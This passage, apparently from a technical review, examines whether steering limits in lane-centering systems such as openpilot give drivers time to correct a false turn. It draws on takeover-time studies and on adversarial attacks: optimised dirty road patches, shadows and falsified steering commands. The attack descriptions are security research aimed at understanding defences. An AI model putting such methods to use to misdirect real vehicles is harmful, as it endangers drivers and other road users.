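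The car also needs an accurate position along the road. On a transition curve where lateral acceleration builds up at 1 m/s³, a position error of 10 m at 30 m/s shifts the expected lateral acceleration by 0.33 m/s², about 1.5 times the allowance Δ. A larger Δ would tolerate such errors but give less protection.

Roads also change faster than maps. At roadworks, temporary markings may shift a lane sideways by 3.5 m. If the map still showed the old lane, a car with a Δ of 0.22 m/s² would need about 8 seconds and 240 m to follow the shift. ISO 11270 does not cover temporary or irregular markings, so a system that asked the driver to take over at roadworks would not contradict the standard, though customers might find it a nuisance.

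A road's banking provides a little information about its curvature without a map. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, describe how superelevation, the inward tilt of a bend, combines with tyre friction to turn a car. Steering torque depends mainly on the tyres' contribution. Suppose a torque limit corresponds to a lateral acceleration of 0.22 m/s² on a level road. On a bend with a 6% slope, gravity adds about 0.59 m/s², so the car can reach 0.81 m/s² and follow a radius of about 1.1 km at 30 m/s. False lines painted on a level straight don't add banking, so the car there is still limited to 0.22 m/s². The same limit applies on a real bend that is flat, and a road that slopes outward reduces the available lateral acceleration further.

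A wrong map could itself make the car leave its lane. If the map shows a straight road where there is a bend requiring 2 m/s², a strict limiter holds the car to 0.22 m/s² even though the camera has detected the lane correctly. Once fully in the bend, the car runs wide by about 0.9 m in the first second. A developer could avoid this by using disagreement between map and camera only to warn the driver, but then the fixed ceiling would still determine how far the car moves before the driver responds.

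## Experiments on drivers faced with wrong steering

According to the calculations, a driver has to start correcting within 0.78 seconds to keep a RAV4 inside a highway lane if lateral acceleration is limited to 3 m/s², and within 1.28 seconds if the limit is 0.8 m/s². Several research groups have made a car or a simulator steer wrongly while someone supervised it, and measured how quickly that person responded.

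Much of the research on takeover time measures how quickly drivers respond to a warning. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, defines takeover time as the interval between a takeover request and the driver's first conscious input. Researchers usually detect that input when the steering wheel turns by more than 2° or the brake pedal moves past 10% of its travel. An attack that misdirects the car with a false lane line comes with no takeover request, so the relevant experiments are those on silent failures, in which the automation steers wrongly or stops steering without any alert.

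Dashboards often fail to report poor lane detection even when nobody is attacking the car. In *Silence Is Not Assurance*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared the lane status on the dashboards of 13 models with the confidence of a separate vision system, over about 11 hours of real driving. They estimate that the dashboard reported a lost lane in only 47% of the seconds when the markings were hard to perceive. Sometimes the dashboard didn't report a lost lane although the vision system had low confidence and the driver wasn't in control. In those cases, the car's position in the lane over the next three seconds varied about 60% more than when the dashboard and vision system agreed. Neither system is a perfect reference, but a driver who relies on the dashboard may get no warning of poor lane detection.

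### The origin of the 2.5-second figure

Sato and colleagues took their figure for driver reaction time from the California Department of Motor Vehicles' handbook for commercial drivers. The handbook gives an average of 1.75 seconds for the brain to recognise a hazard that the eyes have seen and another 0.75 to 1 second for the body to act, a total of 2.5 to 2.75 seconds. British guidelines and the US National Safety Council use 3 seconds. Sato and colleagues chose 2.5 seconds, the smallest of these values, to avoid exaggerating their attack.

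The figure commonly refers to braking, as they acknowledge, but they justify applying it to steering by analogy. In ordinary driving, people steer all the time but brake only when something calls for it. Under lane centering, drivers also steer only when needed, so reaching for the wheel should take about as long as reaching for the brake.

The analogy partly holds. According to *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, automation breaks the usual link between eyes and hands, because where the driver looks no longer guides the steering. But most of the 2.5 seconds is spent on recognition, where the analogy is weaker. A driver who brakes for a hazard must first pick it out on the road and judge it, while a driver whose car turns the wrong way sees the whole view swing and may also feel the wheel move and their body lean.

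Sato and colleagues think the true figure is higher. They cite a simulator study of Tesla's Autopilot in which 40% of drivers failed to react in time to avoid a crash that came 6.2 seconds after the system stopped working. However, that finding is about the slowest drivers, and many of the others may have reacted quickly.

### Attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel

A driver holding the wheel can resist a wrong turn before consciously deciding to. Garbacik, Mastory and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Lateral Controllability for Automated Driving* with 61 people in a Jeep Cherokee on a closed track, at speeds up to 110 km/h. The car had a prototype lane-centering system, and the experimenters applied unexpected torque to the steering. With one hand on the wheel, drivers could control and recover from torques of up to 1.7 Nm that built up at 5 Nm/s, a rate that reaches 1.7 Nm in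 about a third of a second.

This result directly supports a torque limit, but only a low one. NHTSA's analysts used 3 Nm as their example, and openpilot's 2024 rules allowed the same torque on General Motors cars. On the illustrative car for which 3 Nm holds a lateral acceleration of 1 m/s², 1.7 Nm holds only 0.57 m/s². The result also comes from only one model of car, and it doesn't show that a slightly higher torque would have been too much.

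In *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020) studied the timing of the response more closely. Twenty staff and students of the University of Leeds sat in a stationary simulator with their hands loosely on a wheel that turned with the automation. They travelled at 8 m/s (29 km/h) on a 3 m wide road around a bend with an 80 m radius. At some point in each 15-second trial, the car began to turn slightly too much or too little, without any alert. Participants took over by pulling a paddle behind the wheel and then steered back.

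In the most severe failure that the researchers repeated, the car went straight on at a bend. It would have left the road after 2.23 seconds, but according to the fitted results, drivers took over after about 1.1 seconds on average. Across all the trials, drivers left the road nine times (0.25% of cases).

That success rate overstates how well drivers would do on a real road. The simulator treated the car as a single point, so it left the road only when that point had moved about 1.5 m from the middle. A car as wide as a RAV4 would have had 0.435 m to spare on the same road. Each participant also went through 192 trials, all of which contained a failure, though sometimes a negligible one. Participants therefore had reason to expect the car to turn off course several times a minute, which few motorway drivers expect.

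A driver who does not expect wrong steering may do nothing, even while watching the road. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review, describes a closed-track study by Victor and colleagues in which 38% of participants did not respond when the car drifted into the next lane, and more than 30% failed to avoid stationary objects. These participants had heard about the system's limitations beforehand and had their eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. The review also cites an experiment in which 75% of participants could not prevent a lane departure after the automation switched off without warning.

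Before intervening, Victor's participants had to conclude that the car was making a mistake and was not about to correct it. The better a system normally drives, the longer a reasonable person may wait for it to correct itself. A limit on steering gives drivers more time to recognise that they need to intervene, but does not ensure that they will.

### Attentive drivers with their hands off

*Evaluation of simulated Level 2 hands-free driving in real traffic*, by Witt, Raisch and colleagues, describes a BMW test of 20 hands-free drivers on highways around Phoenix, Arizona. Eight of them regularly used driver assistance. They drove at about 65 to 70 mph (105 to 113 km/h) with a safety driver in the passenger seat. When the participant was attentive and the space alongside was empty, the safety driver made the car drift towards the right shoulder. The first drift came with an urgent takeover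 request and the second with no warning.

The 18 people whose videos survived reacted between 0.417 and 1.435 seconds after the sideways movement began. Drivers began steering almost as soon as their hands touched the wheel. They reacted significantly later without the warning, even though the silent drift was their second and they had reason to be alert. They might have reacted later still if the silent drift had come first.

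Witt and colleagues conclude that attentive drivers can control such drifts. Nobody crashed or began to swerve, although the safety driver helped to stabilise the car after some strong reactions. But several drivers crossed the lane marking with one wheel, so although the shoulder had room, these drifts were recoverable only in the weaker sense. The empty shoulder may also have made the drivers less hurried. In a follow-up study, BMW found that drivers reacted significantly faster when the car was close to another object.

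The paper doesn't give the lateral acceleration of the drifts, so it is hard to say what limit would have kept every car in its lane. The quickest drivers reacted fast enough to meet the 0.78-second deadline at 3 m/s², but the slowest would have missed even the 1.28-second deadline at 0.8 m/s².

Drivers fared worse in *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study with 32 participants. The steering assistance reached its limit in a bend, and every participant ended up in the oncoming lane. Their steering reactions took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, which the researchers attribute partly to "hands-on time" that partial automation adds to the usual reaction. In a bend that requires 2 m/s² of lateral acceleration, a centred RAV4 whose steering straightens instantly crosses a highway lane line after 0.86 seconds, so all of these reactions would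 have been too late.

Garbacik and colleagues also found that hand position significantly affected whether drivers could recover, but two other experiments seem to contradict them. In *Controllability of Partially Automated Driving functions* (Naujoks, Purucker and colleagues, 2015), some drivers could take their hands off the wheel for 120 seconds at a time and others for only 10, and the longer interval did not impair their reactions. *Driving performance at lateral system limits during partially automated driving* (Naujoks, Purucker and colleagues, 2017) again found no effect on controllability.

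In both experiments, though, most drivers kept their hands on the wheel even when they were allowed to let go. The experiments therefore mainly compared drivers who were allowed to let go with drivers who were not, and do not show that a driver with both hands in their lap corrects as quickly as one holding the wheel.

fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) is harder to explain away. fka, an engineering company in Aachen, ran four simulator studies and a field test with its partners for the VDA, the German carmakers' association. It concludes that the option of driving hands-free did not prolong intervention times at the system's limits, and that monitoring the driver's gaze can make up for the physical disadvantage. A driver who watches the road closely may indeed gain more from early detection than they lose by reaching for the wheel. That is most plausible when the problem develops over a few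 seconds. When the whole deadline is 0.78 seconds, the reach takes up a larger share of it.

### Distracted drivers

In half of their trials, Mole and colleagues asked participants to listen for certain letters, press a button when they heard one and keep count. The task occupied drivers' thoughts but left their eyes and hands free. It delayed takeover by an average of 0.19 seconds in the repeated failures and made responses more variable. The first steering correction was also about 12% smaller than in equally urgent situations without the task.

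These effects matter most for the slowest responses, even though they look small. Mole and colleagues used the measured variation to predict how often a driver would take over too late. For a failure that would take the car off the road in 2 seconds, the predicted rate rose from 1.3% to 4.4% with the listening task. They consider these rates a lower bound for real roads.

Naujoks and colleagues found that working on a touch display had no effect on controllability when a moving simulator suddenly withdrew its steering, although looking away should be worse than listening because it removes the view of the lane. Contact with the wheel may explain this result too, since drivers can feel the steering change while looking elsewhere. Earlier silent-failure studies reviewed by Mole and colleagues, however, found slower responses under distraction, and one also found more lane excursions. The evidence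 doesn't give a single takeover time for a distracted driver. It also doesn't rule out that a driver who is looking down, with both hands off the wheel, will notice nothing until the car is well out of its lane.

### Sudden pulls and gentle drifts

A steering limit makes a false turn gentler and therefore harder to notice. A sharp pull tugs at the driver's hands and pushes the body sideways, whereas a slow drift may at first show only as a small change in the view. If drivers take much longer to notice a gentle turn, they lose some of the extra time the limit gives them.

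The failures in the Leeds experiment ranged from a missed bend to an error that a driver could ignore for several seconds. Mole and colleagues found that drivers took over later when the failure was gentler, by about 0.64 seconds for each additional second before the car would have left the road. The remaining 0.36 seconds added to the safety margin.

The next table applies this relationship to the four failures that every participant faced repeatedly. The lateral accelerations are the errors in turning rate, converted at 8 m/s. The last two columns come from calculating the drift up to the average takeover, with the simulator's half-second build-up.

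| Lateral acceleration error | Car would leave the road after | Average takeover after | Drift at takeover | Sideways speed at takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 m/s² | 2.23 s | 1.1 s | 0.29 m | 0.68 m/s |
| 0.17 m/s² | 4.68 s | 2.7 s | 0.49 m | 0.41 m/s |
| 0.07 m/s² | 7.12 s | 4.2 s | 0.57 m | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.04 m/s² | 9.55 s | 5.8 s | 0.64 m | 0.23 m/s |

The car drifted more than twice as far before takeover when the error was 19 times smaller, because drivers waited until the deviation was plain to see. With a fixed reaction time, the drift would have been 19 times shorter. Calculations that hold takeover time constant while lowering the limit, as the earlier tables do, therefore overstate the benefit of a low limit.

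A lower limit still helped. In the gentlest failure, drivers had almost 4 seconds left when they took over, compared with 1.1 seconds in the most severe, and the car was moving sideways a third as fast, so they could correct it calmly. The disadvantage appears in narrow lanes, because a drift of 0.64 m fits within a highway's 0.735 m margin but is more than twice the 0.285 m margin of a local road. Drivers might respond sooner if they saw the line that close, but the experiment did not vary road width.

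Its simulator also did not move, so participants could see the error and feel the wheel turn but could not feel the car accelerate sideways. The sharper failures might have been even easier to detect on a real road. The speed was low too. A sideways speed of 0.68 m/s turns a car about 5° from its path at 8 m/s but only 1.3° at 30 m/s, so the same drift gives a weaker visual cue on a motorway.

The most severe row happens to match the lowest ceiling that Regulation 79 allows at 100 to 130 km/h. With a half-second build-up, a driver who corrects at 3 m/s² must take over within about 1.45 seconds to keep a RAV4 in a highway lane. The average takeover time of 1.1 seconds is early enough, but the standard deviation in the fitted model is roughly 0.34 seconds, so about 15% of takeovers would come too late. This estimate is optimistic, because participants needed another 0.64 seconds on average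 to reach their largest steering angle.

The experiment provides little evidence about how quickly drivers would take over in a false turn at 3 m/s². Extending the fitted line to such a turn in a highway lane gives an average takeover time of about 0.55 seconds, which is within the deadline of 0.78 seconds. But the same line gives a takeover time of zero when the car is half a second from leaving the road, so it must become inaccurate somewhere between the tested conditions and that point.

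### How well 2.5 seconds fits the measurements

Attentive drivers responded within 1.5 seconds in BMW's experiment and within 1.8 seconds in the cornering experiment. Mole and colleagues describe 1 to 2 seconds as typical of earlier laboratory studies in which the need to steer was obvious. The 2.5-second reaction time in the attack research is therefore too long as an average for a driver who is watching the road when the car's steering is obviously wrong.

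Mole and colleagues cite an estimate that drivers who have never experienced a takeover request respond about a second later than those who have. They added a second to their own predictions, which is more reasonable for drivers who aren't expecting trouble. They considered cars that go straight on in typical British bends, on a rural road at 60 mph and a motorway at 70 mph. With the added second, more than 75% of these failures ended with the car leaving its lane.

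Even with a shorter assumed reaction time, the driver often responds too late to keep the car in its lane. The dirty road patch took a car out of its lane in under 0.91 seconds on average, which is too soon for most of the measured reactions. The shorter time does reduce how far the car goes. At Regulation 79's limits, the car is partly in the next lane when an attentive driver responds after 1.5 seconds, but two lanes over when the handbook's driver responds.

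comma.ai's premise, that its limits leave an attentive driver time to react safely, faces the same measurements. If a car can deviate by 1 m in 0.9 seconds, only the quicker of BMW's drivers would have begun to steer by then, and beginning to steer does not stop the sideways motion. The premise is more convincing for cars whose steering is much weaker than the standard permits, such as one that can manage only 0.8 m/s².

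According to fka's *Safety requirements for Steer-by-Wire-Steering Systems* (2022), a fault is "simply controllable" under ISO 26262 if more than 99% of average drivers can prevent harm, and "normally controllable" if more than 85% can. For a steering fault to count as controllable in fka's own test-track experiments, at least 20 drivers had to provide valid results, and all of them had to stay in the lane.

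Even if all 20 drivers in such a test succeed, one can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is above about 86%, which is just enough for "normally controllable". Demonstrating 99% with the same confidence would take 299 drivers and no failures. The BMW study recorded 18 drivers, and several wheels crossed the line, so it would not pass fka's rule if the lane marking were the boundary. The thousands of successful trials in the Leeds data came from the same few practised people, so they can't replace tests on thousands of surprised drivers.

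### Would drivers take over before the car turns?

A driver who distrusts a strange patch and takes the wheel before reaching it doesn't need to react fast. To find out whether drivers would do this, Sato and colleagues surveyed 100 people online, all with driving experience, 79% of whom had used at least one lane-centering system. The participants imagined that such a system was steering and looked at still images of a local road, showing the view 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the attack would succeed. For each image, they said whether they would take over.

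Fewer than 25% of survey participants chose to take over before the patch took effect, even with the most conspicuous of three designs. At 2.5 seconds or more before the car would leave its lane, the share was below 20% for that design and below 15% for the two subtler ones, which was about the same as for a clean patch with no pattern. Participants did not know that the survey was about attacks.

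Respondents said what they would do based on a still image, without feeling a car begin to turn. The percentages therefore can't show how many drivers would correct the steering once it went wrong, or how soon. They suggest only that a dirty patch does not look like a reason to take over.

The selection of participants also lowered the measured takeover rate by excluding the most cautious drivers. Sato and colleagues accepted only people who would leave the system on when they saw the same road without a patch, because the attack targets drivers who like to use the system. The researchers expect real takeover rates to be lower still, since a patch on a highway is further away and harder to see, and digitally added patches may look less natural than printed ones. However, a question about taking over does not count wary drivers who might just put a hand on the wheel and wait, which was enough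 to recover from 1.7 Nm in the Jeep experiment.

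## Attack experiments with steering limits in force

Security researchers deceive the lane-keeping system and observe how the car responds, usually with a simulated driver or none at all, whereas the driver experiments made a car steer wrongly to see how the person behind the wheel responded. What the attack results show about steering limits depends on which limits were active. Most of this work took place in simulators, without a panda or a real EPS.

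Sato and colleagues ran their dirty road patch experiments mainly on openpilot 0.7.0, from December 2019. Because comma.ai has since moved to models trained end to end, the success rates are a poor guide to today's openpilot. The analysis of how a steering limit affects a car's path still applies, because that relation is a matter of geometry.

### From one deceived frame to a second of deception

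In Sato and colleagues' set-up, the steering limit of 0.25° every 10 milliseconds meant that a single deceived frame could move the car sideways by at most 0.3 mm at 45 mph. Twenty deceived frames in a row, which take one second, can move it about 0.7 m, far more than the 6 mm that twenty separate shifts of 0.3 mm would add up to.

The reason is that each frame adds to the steering angle left by the previous one, the angle keeps turning the car, and the car's new heading keeps carrying it sideways. If the steering angle grows at a constant rate, sideways displacement grows with the cube of time, so twice as many frames move the car eight times as far. The table shows this for a car at 45 mph (72 km/h) with a steering ratio of 15 and a wheelbase of 2.7 m. It assumes that the steering turns at the full permitted rate throughout and that the tyres don't slip.

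| Deceived frames in a row | Time | Sideways displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 s | 0.09 mm |
| 5 | 0.25 s | 11 mm |
| 10 | 0.50 s | 91 mm |
| 15 | 0.75 s | 0.31 m |
| 20 | 1.00 s | 0.73 m |

(For a single frame, 0.3 mm is the more cautious upper bound.)

A centred RAV4 can cross the line in fifteen frames on a local road, and in twenty frames on a highway it ends up almost exactly on it. The rate limit therefore protects very well against a momentary error, such as a flash of glare or one misread image, but only weakly against a deception that lasts a second.

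Having to deceive the system frame after frame makes the attacker's job harder. Sato and colleagues measured this effect by comparing two ways of designing a patch. Their method calculated how the car would move in response to the patch and adjusted the pattern to suit the later views. The alternative optimised the pattern for a single frame, with some random variation in position and angle. On a patch area 36 m long, their method succeeded in every scenario and the alternative succeeded in half. At 12 m, the success rates were 66% and zero.

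The researchers also drew plain white lines across the same area and kept the most successful line for each scenario. These lines worked in 54% of scenarios when the area was 36 m long, but in only 2.5% when it was 12 m long. An attacker facing this limit therefore needs a long stretch of road or a carefully calculated pattern, and does better with both.

A tighter limit would change the car's path from the one a patch was designed for, but the patches tolerated such differences. When Sato and colleagues added random errors to the car's motion, so that it was typically about 1 m from its planned position, 95% of the attacks still succeeded. An attacker who knew the tighter limit could also account for it when designing the patch.

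### Eighty scenarios without a car

The main result comes from 80 simulated scenarios. Sato and colleagues took 40 ten-second clips, half on highways and half on local roads, from recordings of people driving a Toyota RAV4 between San Jose and San Francisco. For each clip, they simulated one attack to steer the car left and one to steer it right. They digitally inserted the patch into the recorded images. After each frame, they calculated how openpilot's steering would have moved the car, then shifted and rotated the next image to match.

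An attack counted as a success if it moved the car sideways by the lane margin within 2.5 seconds. The best-disguised patches succeeded in 97.5% of the 80 scenarios, in 0.903 seconds on average. Two designs that were more conspicuous succeeded in all 80, in slightly less than 0.89 seconds on average. These averages include both highways and local roads, and the car had to move less than half as far on local roads as on highways.

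Weaker deceptions took longer. When the false pattern covered only about half of the patch area, the success rate fell to 93.8% and the average time rose to 1.28 seconds. At 40% coverage, the success rate was 76.3% and the average time was 1.63 seconds. The extra time matters for a real driver, because every attentive driver in BMW's hands-free experiment had reacted within 1.435 seconds. The success rates don't reflect this, because Sato and colleagues' criterion counts attacks that take 0.9 and 1.63 seconds equally as successes.

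To check whether a printed patch would work as well as a digital one, the researchers built a 1:12 scale paper road and pointed openpilot's own camera device at it. The requested steering angle was 0.9° to the right without the patch and 24.5° to the left with it, close to the 23.4° the patch was designed to produce. The camera was stationary, and the test measured only the requested angle, not actual steering. At a limit of 0.25° every 10 milliseconds, the steering would have needed almost a second to turn that far.

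openpilot's 2025 check would not allow such an angle at motorway speed, although a car at the limits of that check still leaves a highway lane in just over a second.

### Whether the simulated paths stayed within 3 m/s²

Sato and colleagues don't report lateral acceleration, but we can estimate it from how far the car moved sideways and how long it took. Their shorter preliminary paper gives times for three highway runs. Their later paper adds a highway and a local road in LGSVL, a driving simulator with a more realistic model of tyres and suspension. If lateral acceleration grew steadily from zero while the car moved a distance y sideways in time t, the jerk was 6y/t³ and the final lateral acceleration was 6y/t².

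| Run | Speed | Displacement and time | Jerk | Final lateral acceleration | Time with a 3 m/s² ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded highway 1 | 126 km/h | 0.745 m in 0.9 s | 6.1 m/s³ | 5.5 m/s² | 0.94 s |
| Recorded highway 2 | 105 km/h | 0.745 m in 1.0 s | 4.5 m/s³ | 4.5 m/s² | 1.01 s |
| Simulated highway (preliminary) | 72 km/h | 0.745 m in 1.3 s | 2.0 m/s³ | 2.6 m/s² | 1.3 s |
| Simulated highway (later) | 105 km/h | 0.76 m in 0.97 s | 5.0 m/s³ | 4.8 m/s² | 0.99 s |
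| Simulated local road | 72 km/h | 0.55 m in 1.36 s | 1.3 m/s³ | 1.8 m/s² | 1.36 s |

On this estimate, the three fastest runs exceeded 3 m/s² shortly before the car left its lane, and the two slower ones stayed below it. The estimate depends on the shape of the turn. If a car could reach its full lateral acceleration instantly, it would move 0.745 m in 0.9 seconds at only 1.8 m/s², so the published times don't prove that any run broke the limit.

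The uncertainty is less important given the last column, which shows how long the same turn would have taken if a limiter had capped acceleration at 3 m/s². The cap delays the attack by at most 0.04 seconds, because the car spends most of the available time building up its turn. In the later highway simulation, the estimated jerk happens to equal the 5 m/s³ limit in Regulation 79, so a car that complied with the regulation could have followed nearly the same path.

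The times in the preliminary paper of Sato and colleagues also indicate which limit set the pace. With a limit on steering angle rate, jerk grows with the square of speed, so the time to cover a fixed distance sideways should shrink in proportion to

v^(−2/3)

Starting from 0.9 seconds at 126 km/h, this rule predicts 1.02 seconds at 105 km/h and 1.31 seconds at 72 km/h, close to the reported 1.0 and 1.3 seconds. If lateral acceleration and jerk had been the binding limits, all three runs would have taken about the same time. Three runs with three different patches are weak evidence, but the match suggests that the angle rate was the only steering limit that affected the times.

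### Whether they obeyed the panda's torque rules

The simulated car accepted steering angles rather than torques, so these simulations did not test a torque limit. Sato and colleagues took the 0.25° angle limit from Tinkla, a project that adapts openpilot to Teslas. openpilot steers most Toyotas by torque, so the experiment combined a Toyota RAV4's dimensions with a steering limit meant for Teslas.

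The panda's Toyota rules would probably have slowed the attack, because torque takes at least 1 second to reach its maximum under the 2024 constants and 1.5 seconds under earlier ones. If full torque produces a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² and the car responds in proportion and without delay, the car would cross the highway line after 1.14 seconds at the fastest rise the 2024 constants permit, and after 1.30 seconds under the earlier ones. At 2 m/s², the times are 1.31 and 1.49 seconds.

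The torque rules limit the build-up and could thus add 0.2 to 0.6 seconds to a 0.9-second attack, far more than a 3 m/s² ceiling adds. The attacks would still have succeeded under the 2.5-second criterion, but some would have lasted long enough for an attentive driver to begin steering.

### The Camry and the cardboard boxes

Sato and colleagues also tested a real 2019 Toyota Camry with openpilot installed, on a little-used dead-end road. They placed cardboard boxes just outside the lane to stand in for a barrier or an oncoming vehicle. They replaced the output of openpilot's lane detection with a false sequence recorded in the simulator at the same speed, rather than putting a patch on the road. The car drove at about 45 km/h, the lowest speed at which openpilot would engage on that car.

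The Camry hit the boxes in all ten trials with the false lane, five times with its front and five with its side, and in none of the ten trials without the false lane.

The false data entered openpilot before the steering controller, so the resulting commands had to pass through the panda as usual to reach the Camry's EPS. Sato and colleagues don't mention altering or disabling the panda or the EPS. Both sets of limits were therefore most likely active, which makes this experiment the best evidence from their work that a false lane can move a real car out of its lane without exceeding those limits. They didn't publish the steering torque or lateral acceleration, so we can't tell how close the car came to any limit.

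The Camry's other safety systems did not help. The lane departure warning stayed silent because it used the same false lane data. Toyota's automatic emergency braking never activated, and its forward collision warning sounded in only five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, when the car was about 6 m from the boxes.

The published account doesn't state what the driver was told to do, where their hands were or whether they tried to steer away. The driver presumably didn't intervene, since the purpose was to find out whether the car would hit the boxes. The result therefore shows what happens when nobody corrects the steering, but not whether a driver could have corrected it. Ten trials at the same speed and with the same false lane, but with a driver who was free to intervene, would have tested this directly.

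The low speed also makes the result hard to apply to a highway. At the angle rate used in the simulations, a car without tyre slip needs about 1.4 seconds to move 0.735 m sideways at 45 km/h and 0.8 seconds at 105 km/h. A driver in the Camry might have had more time than a driver on the highway, but the account does not include the time from the start of the false lane to the collision.

### False commands that respect the limits

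An attack on the road surface has to work through the camera, so it can use only part of what the limits permit. Zhou, Schmedding and colleagues (2022), in *Strategic Safety-Critical Attacks Against an Advanced Driver Assistance System*, examined a more powerful attacker who can already change the commands that openpilot sends to the car. This attack gives an idea of the worst that can happen when every command stays within the published limits, though it is not a misdirection attack.

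Zhou and colleagues ran openpilot 0.8.9 in the CARLA driving simulator, with the car travelling at 60 mph (97 km/h) towards a slower vehicle. The simulation did not include the panda, so they constrained their false commands to stay within its limits. Their results therefore depend on how accurately they represented those limits. For steering, they used the same limit of 0.25° per step as Sato and colleagues, which again restricts angle rather than torque.

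Of 1,440 simulated attacks, 83.4% led to a hazard and 44.5% to an accident. A hazard meant leaving the lane, getting too close to the vehicle ahead or stopping for no reason. Most of these attacks involved the accelerator or the brakes. Steering alone accounted for 330 of the 1,201 hazards, and the direction made a great difference. Zhou and colleagues also ran the attacks with a looser steering limit of 0.5° per step, which allows a comparison:

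| False steering | Limit per step | Hazards | Accidents | Average time to hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.5° | 77.9% | 72.9% | 1.11 s |
| Left | 0.25° | 37.5% | 0.4% | 1.33 s |
| Right | 0.5° | 100% | 100% | 1.63 s |
| Right | 0.25° | 100% | 100% | 1.39 s |

Each row represents 240 simulations. With the tighter limit, accidents fell from 175 to one when the attack steered left, but the outcome did not change when it steered right.

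Much of this is explained by the road, which curved left, and by the car's starting lane, which was near the right-hand guardrail. False steering to the right sent the car towards the outside of the bend, where the curve added to the deviation and there was little space before the rail. The car had more room on the left. The tighter limit thus seems to have prevented collisions only where there was space beside the lane. It helped keep drift recoverable in the weaker sense, which only requires the car to avoid hitting anything. More than a third of the attacks that steered left still caused a hazard.

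This comparison is the closest the attack literature comes to an experiment that varies a steering limit, but it wasn't designed as one. The runs with the tighter limit also used a different method of choosing the false commands. When the attack steered right, hazards occurred sooner under the tighter limit. A tighter limit alone should delay them, which suggests that something else also affected the timing.

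Two other features of the simulation made hazards more likely. The attacks waited until the car was already close to the edge of its lane, so the times in the table are for departures that began there, not in the middle. openpilot also kept its lane so poorly in this simulator that, even without an attack, the car touched or crossed a lane line about once every two seconds on average.

The simulated driver prevented none of the hazards from false steering. This was almost inevitable, because Zhou and colleagues gave the driver a reaction time of 2.5 seconds and the hazards came after 1.1 to 1.6 seconds on average. With the tighter limit, the average time to a hazard was 1.3 to 1.4 seconds. That average meets comma.ai's older target of giving the driver one second to react, but the simulated driver was slower than that.

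Speed also mattered when the attacks combined steering with other commands. False steering with acceleration ended in an accident in all 240 runs. Under the tighter limits, false steering with braking caused a hazard in all 240 runs but no accidents. A slower car turns less sharply for a given steering angle and takes longer to reach anything it might hit. Braking may therefore limit the damage from false steering even when it can't keep the car in its lane, although braking hard for no reason creates a danger for traffic behind.

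### False curvature and a driver who reacts

Chen and colleagues came closer to testing recoverability, because they varied how quickly a simulated driver reacted. They ran openpilot 0.9.7 in MetaDrive, a simulator that comma.ai uses, with the car driving at 50 mph (80 km/h) behind other traffic. They added the 3% error to the curvature that openpilot's network requested as the car passed over the place where a patch would lie. Without any intervention, the car left its lane or hit a vehicle beside it in all 120 runs.

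With a driver who reacted after 2.5 seconds, 48.33% of these accidents did not happen. When a software copy of the panda's safety check was added, the figure was 45.83%. The difference is three runs out of 120, well within what chance would produce, so the check added no measurable protection.

It is unclear whether that check covered steering. Chen and colleagues describe it as blocking any command outside a predefined safe range, but they give values only for acceleration (2 m/s²) and braking (−3.5 m/s²). If it covered only those, the experiment did not test a steering limit. If it also covered steering, the result would be expected, since openpilot already limits its own commands. Either way, the result is weak evidence about steering limits in general. The software limits inside openpilot may have slowed all of these departures, but measuring by how much would require runs with those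 limits switched off.

The driver's reaction time mattered more:

| Reaction time | Accidents prevented |
|---|---|
| 1.0 s | 77.5% |
| 1.5 s | 55.8% |
| 2.0 s | 58.1% |
| 2.5 s | 48.3% |
| 3.0 s | 52.5% |
| 3.5 s | 40.0% |

The percentages don't fall evenly, but each comes from about 120 runs, so a figure near 50% is uncertain by roughly nine percentage points in either direction. The clearest difference is between a reaction time of 1 second and all the slower ones, which is consistent with the calculated deadlines, under which a driver has about a second to begin a correction.

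A driver who needs 3.5 seconds to react could prevent 40% of the accidents, even though the dirty road patch took a car out of its lane in under one second. Part of the explanation is probably when the reaction time began. The simulated driver responded to a lane departure warning or to a predicted distance of less than 0.5 m from a lane line. In four of the six traffic scenarios, openpilot came closer to the line than that without any attack. The reaction time could therefore have started before the false curvature had any effect, giving the simulated driver a head start that a real person wouldn't have.

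The traffic ahead also prevented some accidents. With no driver, automatic emergency braking prevented about 40% of the accidents from false curvature. Chen and colleagues explain that the car accelerated towards the vehicle in front, which triggered the brakes and stopped the car before it left its lane. This would not have happened on an empty road. The 40% prevented at a reaction time of 3.5 seconds may consist largely of accidents that braking would have prevented anyway.

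Very low grip also made the interventions less effective. In runs with a driver, the safety check and emergency braking that relied on the falsified data, they prevented 47% of accidents on a dry road, 46% with half the grip and 18% with a quarter of the grip, about that of an icy road. A limit on steering commands gives the driver time to correct, but on ice the tyres may not have enough grip for the correction to work.

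Chen and colleagues acknowledge that fixed rules may not represent how people behave in an emergency. Their rule-based driver always noticed the problem, never waited to see whether the car would correct itself and always steered back to the middle of the lane. The experiments with real drivers suggest that none of these behaviours can be safely assumed.

### Later attacks and defences

No published experiment appears to have tested the same false marking on the same car under several steering limits. Later studies have instead varied the deception or changed the software that responds to it.

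*LanEvil* (2024) tested openpilot in CARLA at speeds up to 45 mph against road damage, tyre marks and other things that might occur without an attacker. Road damage could make openpilot deviate by more than 0.285 m within 2.5 seconds in 92.31% of the frames. A constant lateral acceleration of about 0.09 m/s² is enough to meet this criterion, and Regulation 79 does not let a carmaker declare a maximum below 0.5 m/s² at 45 mph. A system limited to the lowest legal value could fail this test every time, so the success rate can't distinguish a strict limit from a loose one.

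*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* (2024) describes an attack that uses shadows to produce the misleading shapes. In one simulation with openpilot 0.9.5, the car drifted gradually across a two-way street because openpilot treated the opposite lane as drivable space. A gradual drift needs little steering, so it stays well within all the usual limits. It gives an attentive driver more time to react than the dirty road patch does, but the Leeds simulator experiment showed that people also take longer to respond to a gentle error. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Autonomous Driving to Environmental Illusions* (2026) extended the *LanEvil* work with new scenes for openpilot and for a driving system built on a language model, again judging them by how the simulated car drove.

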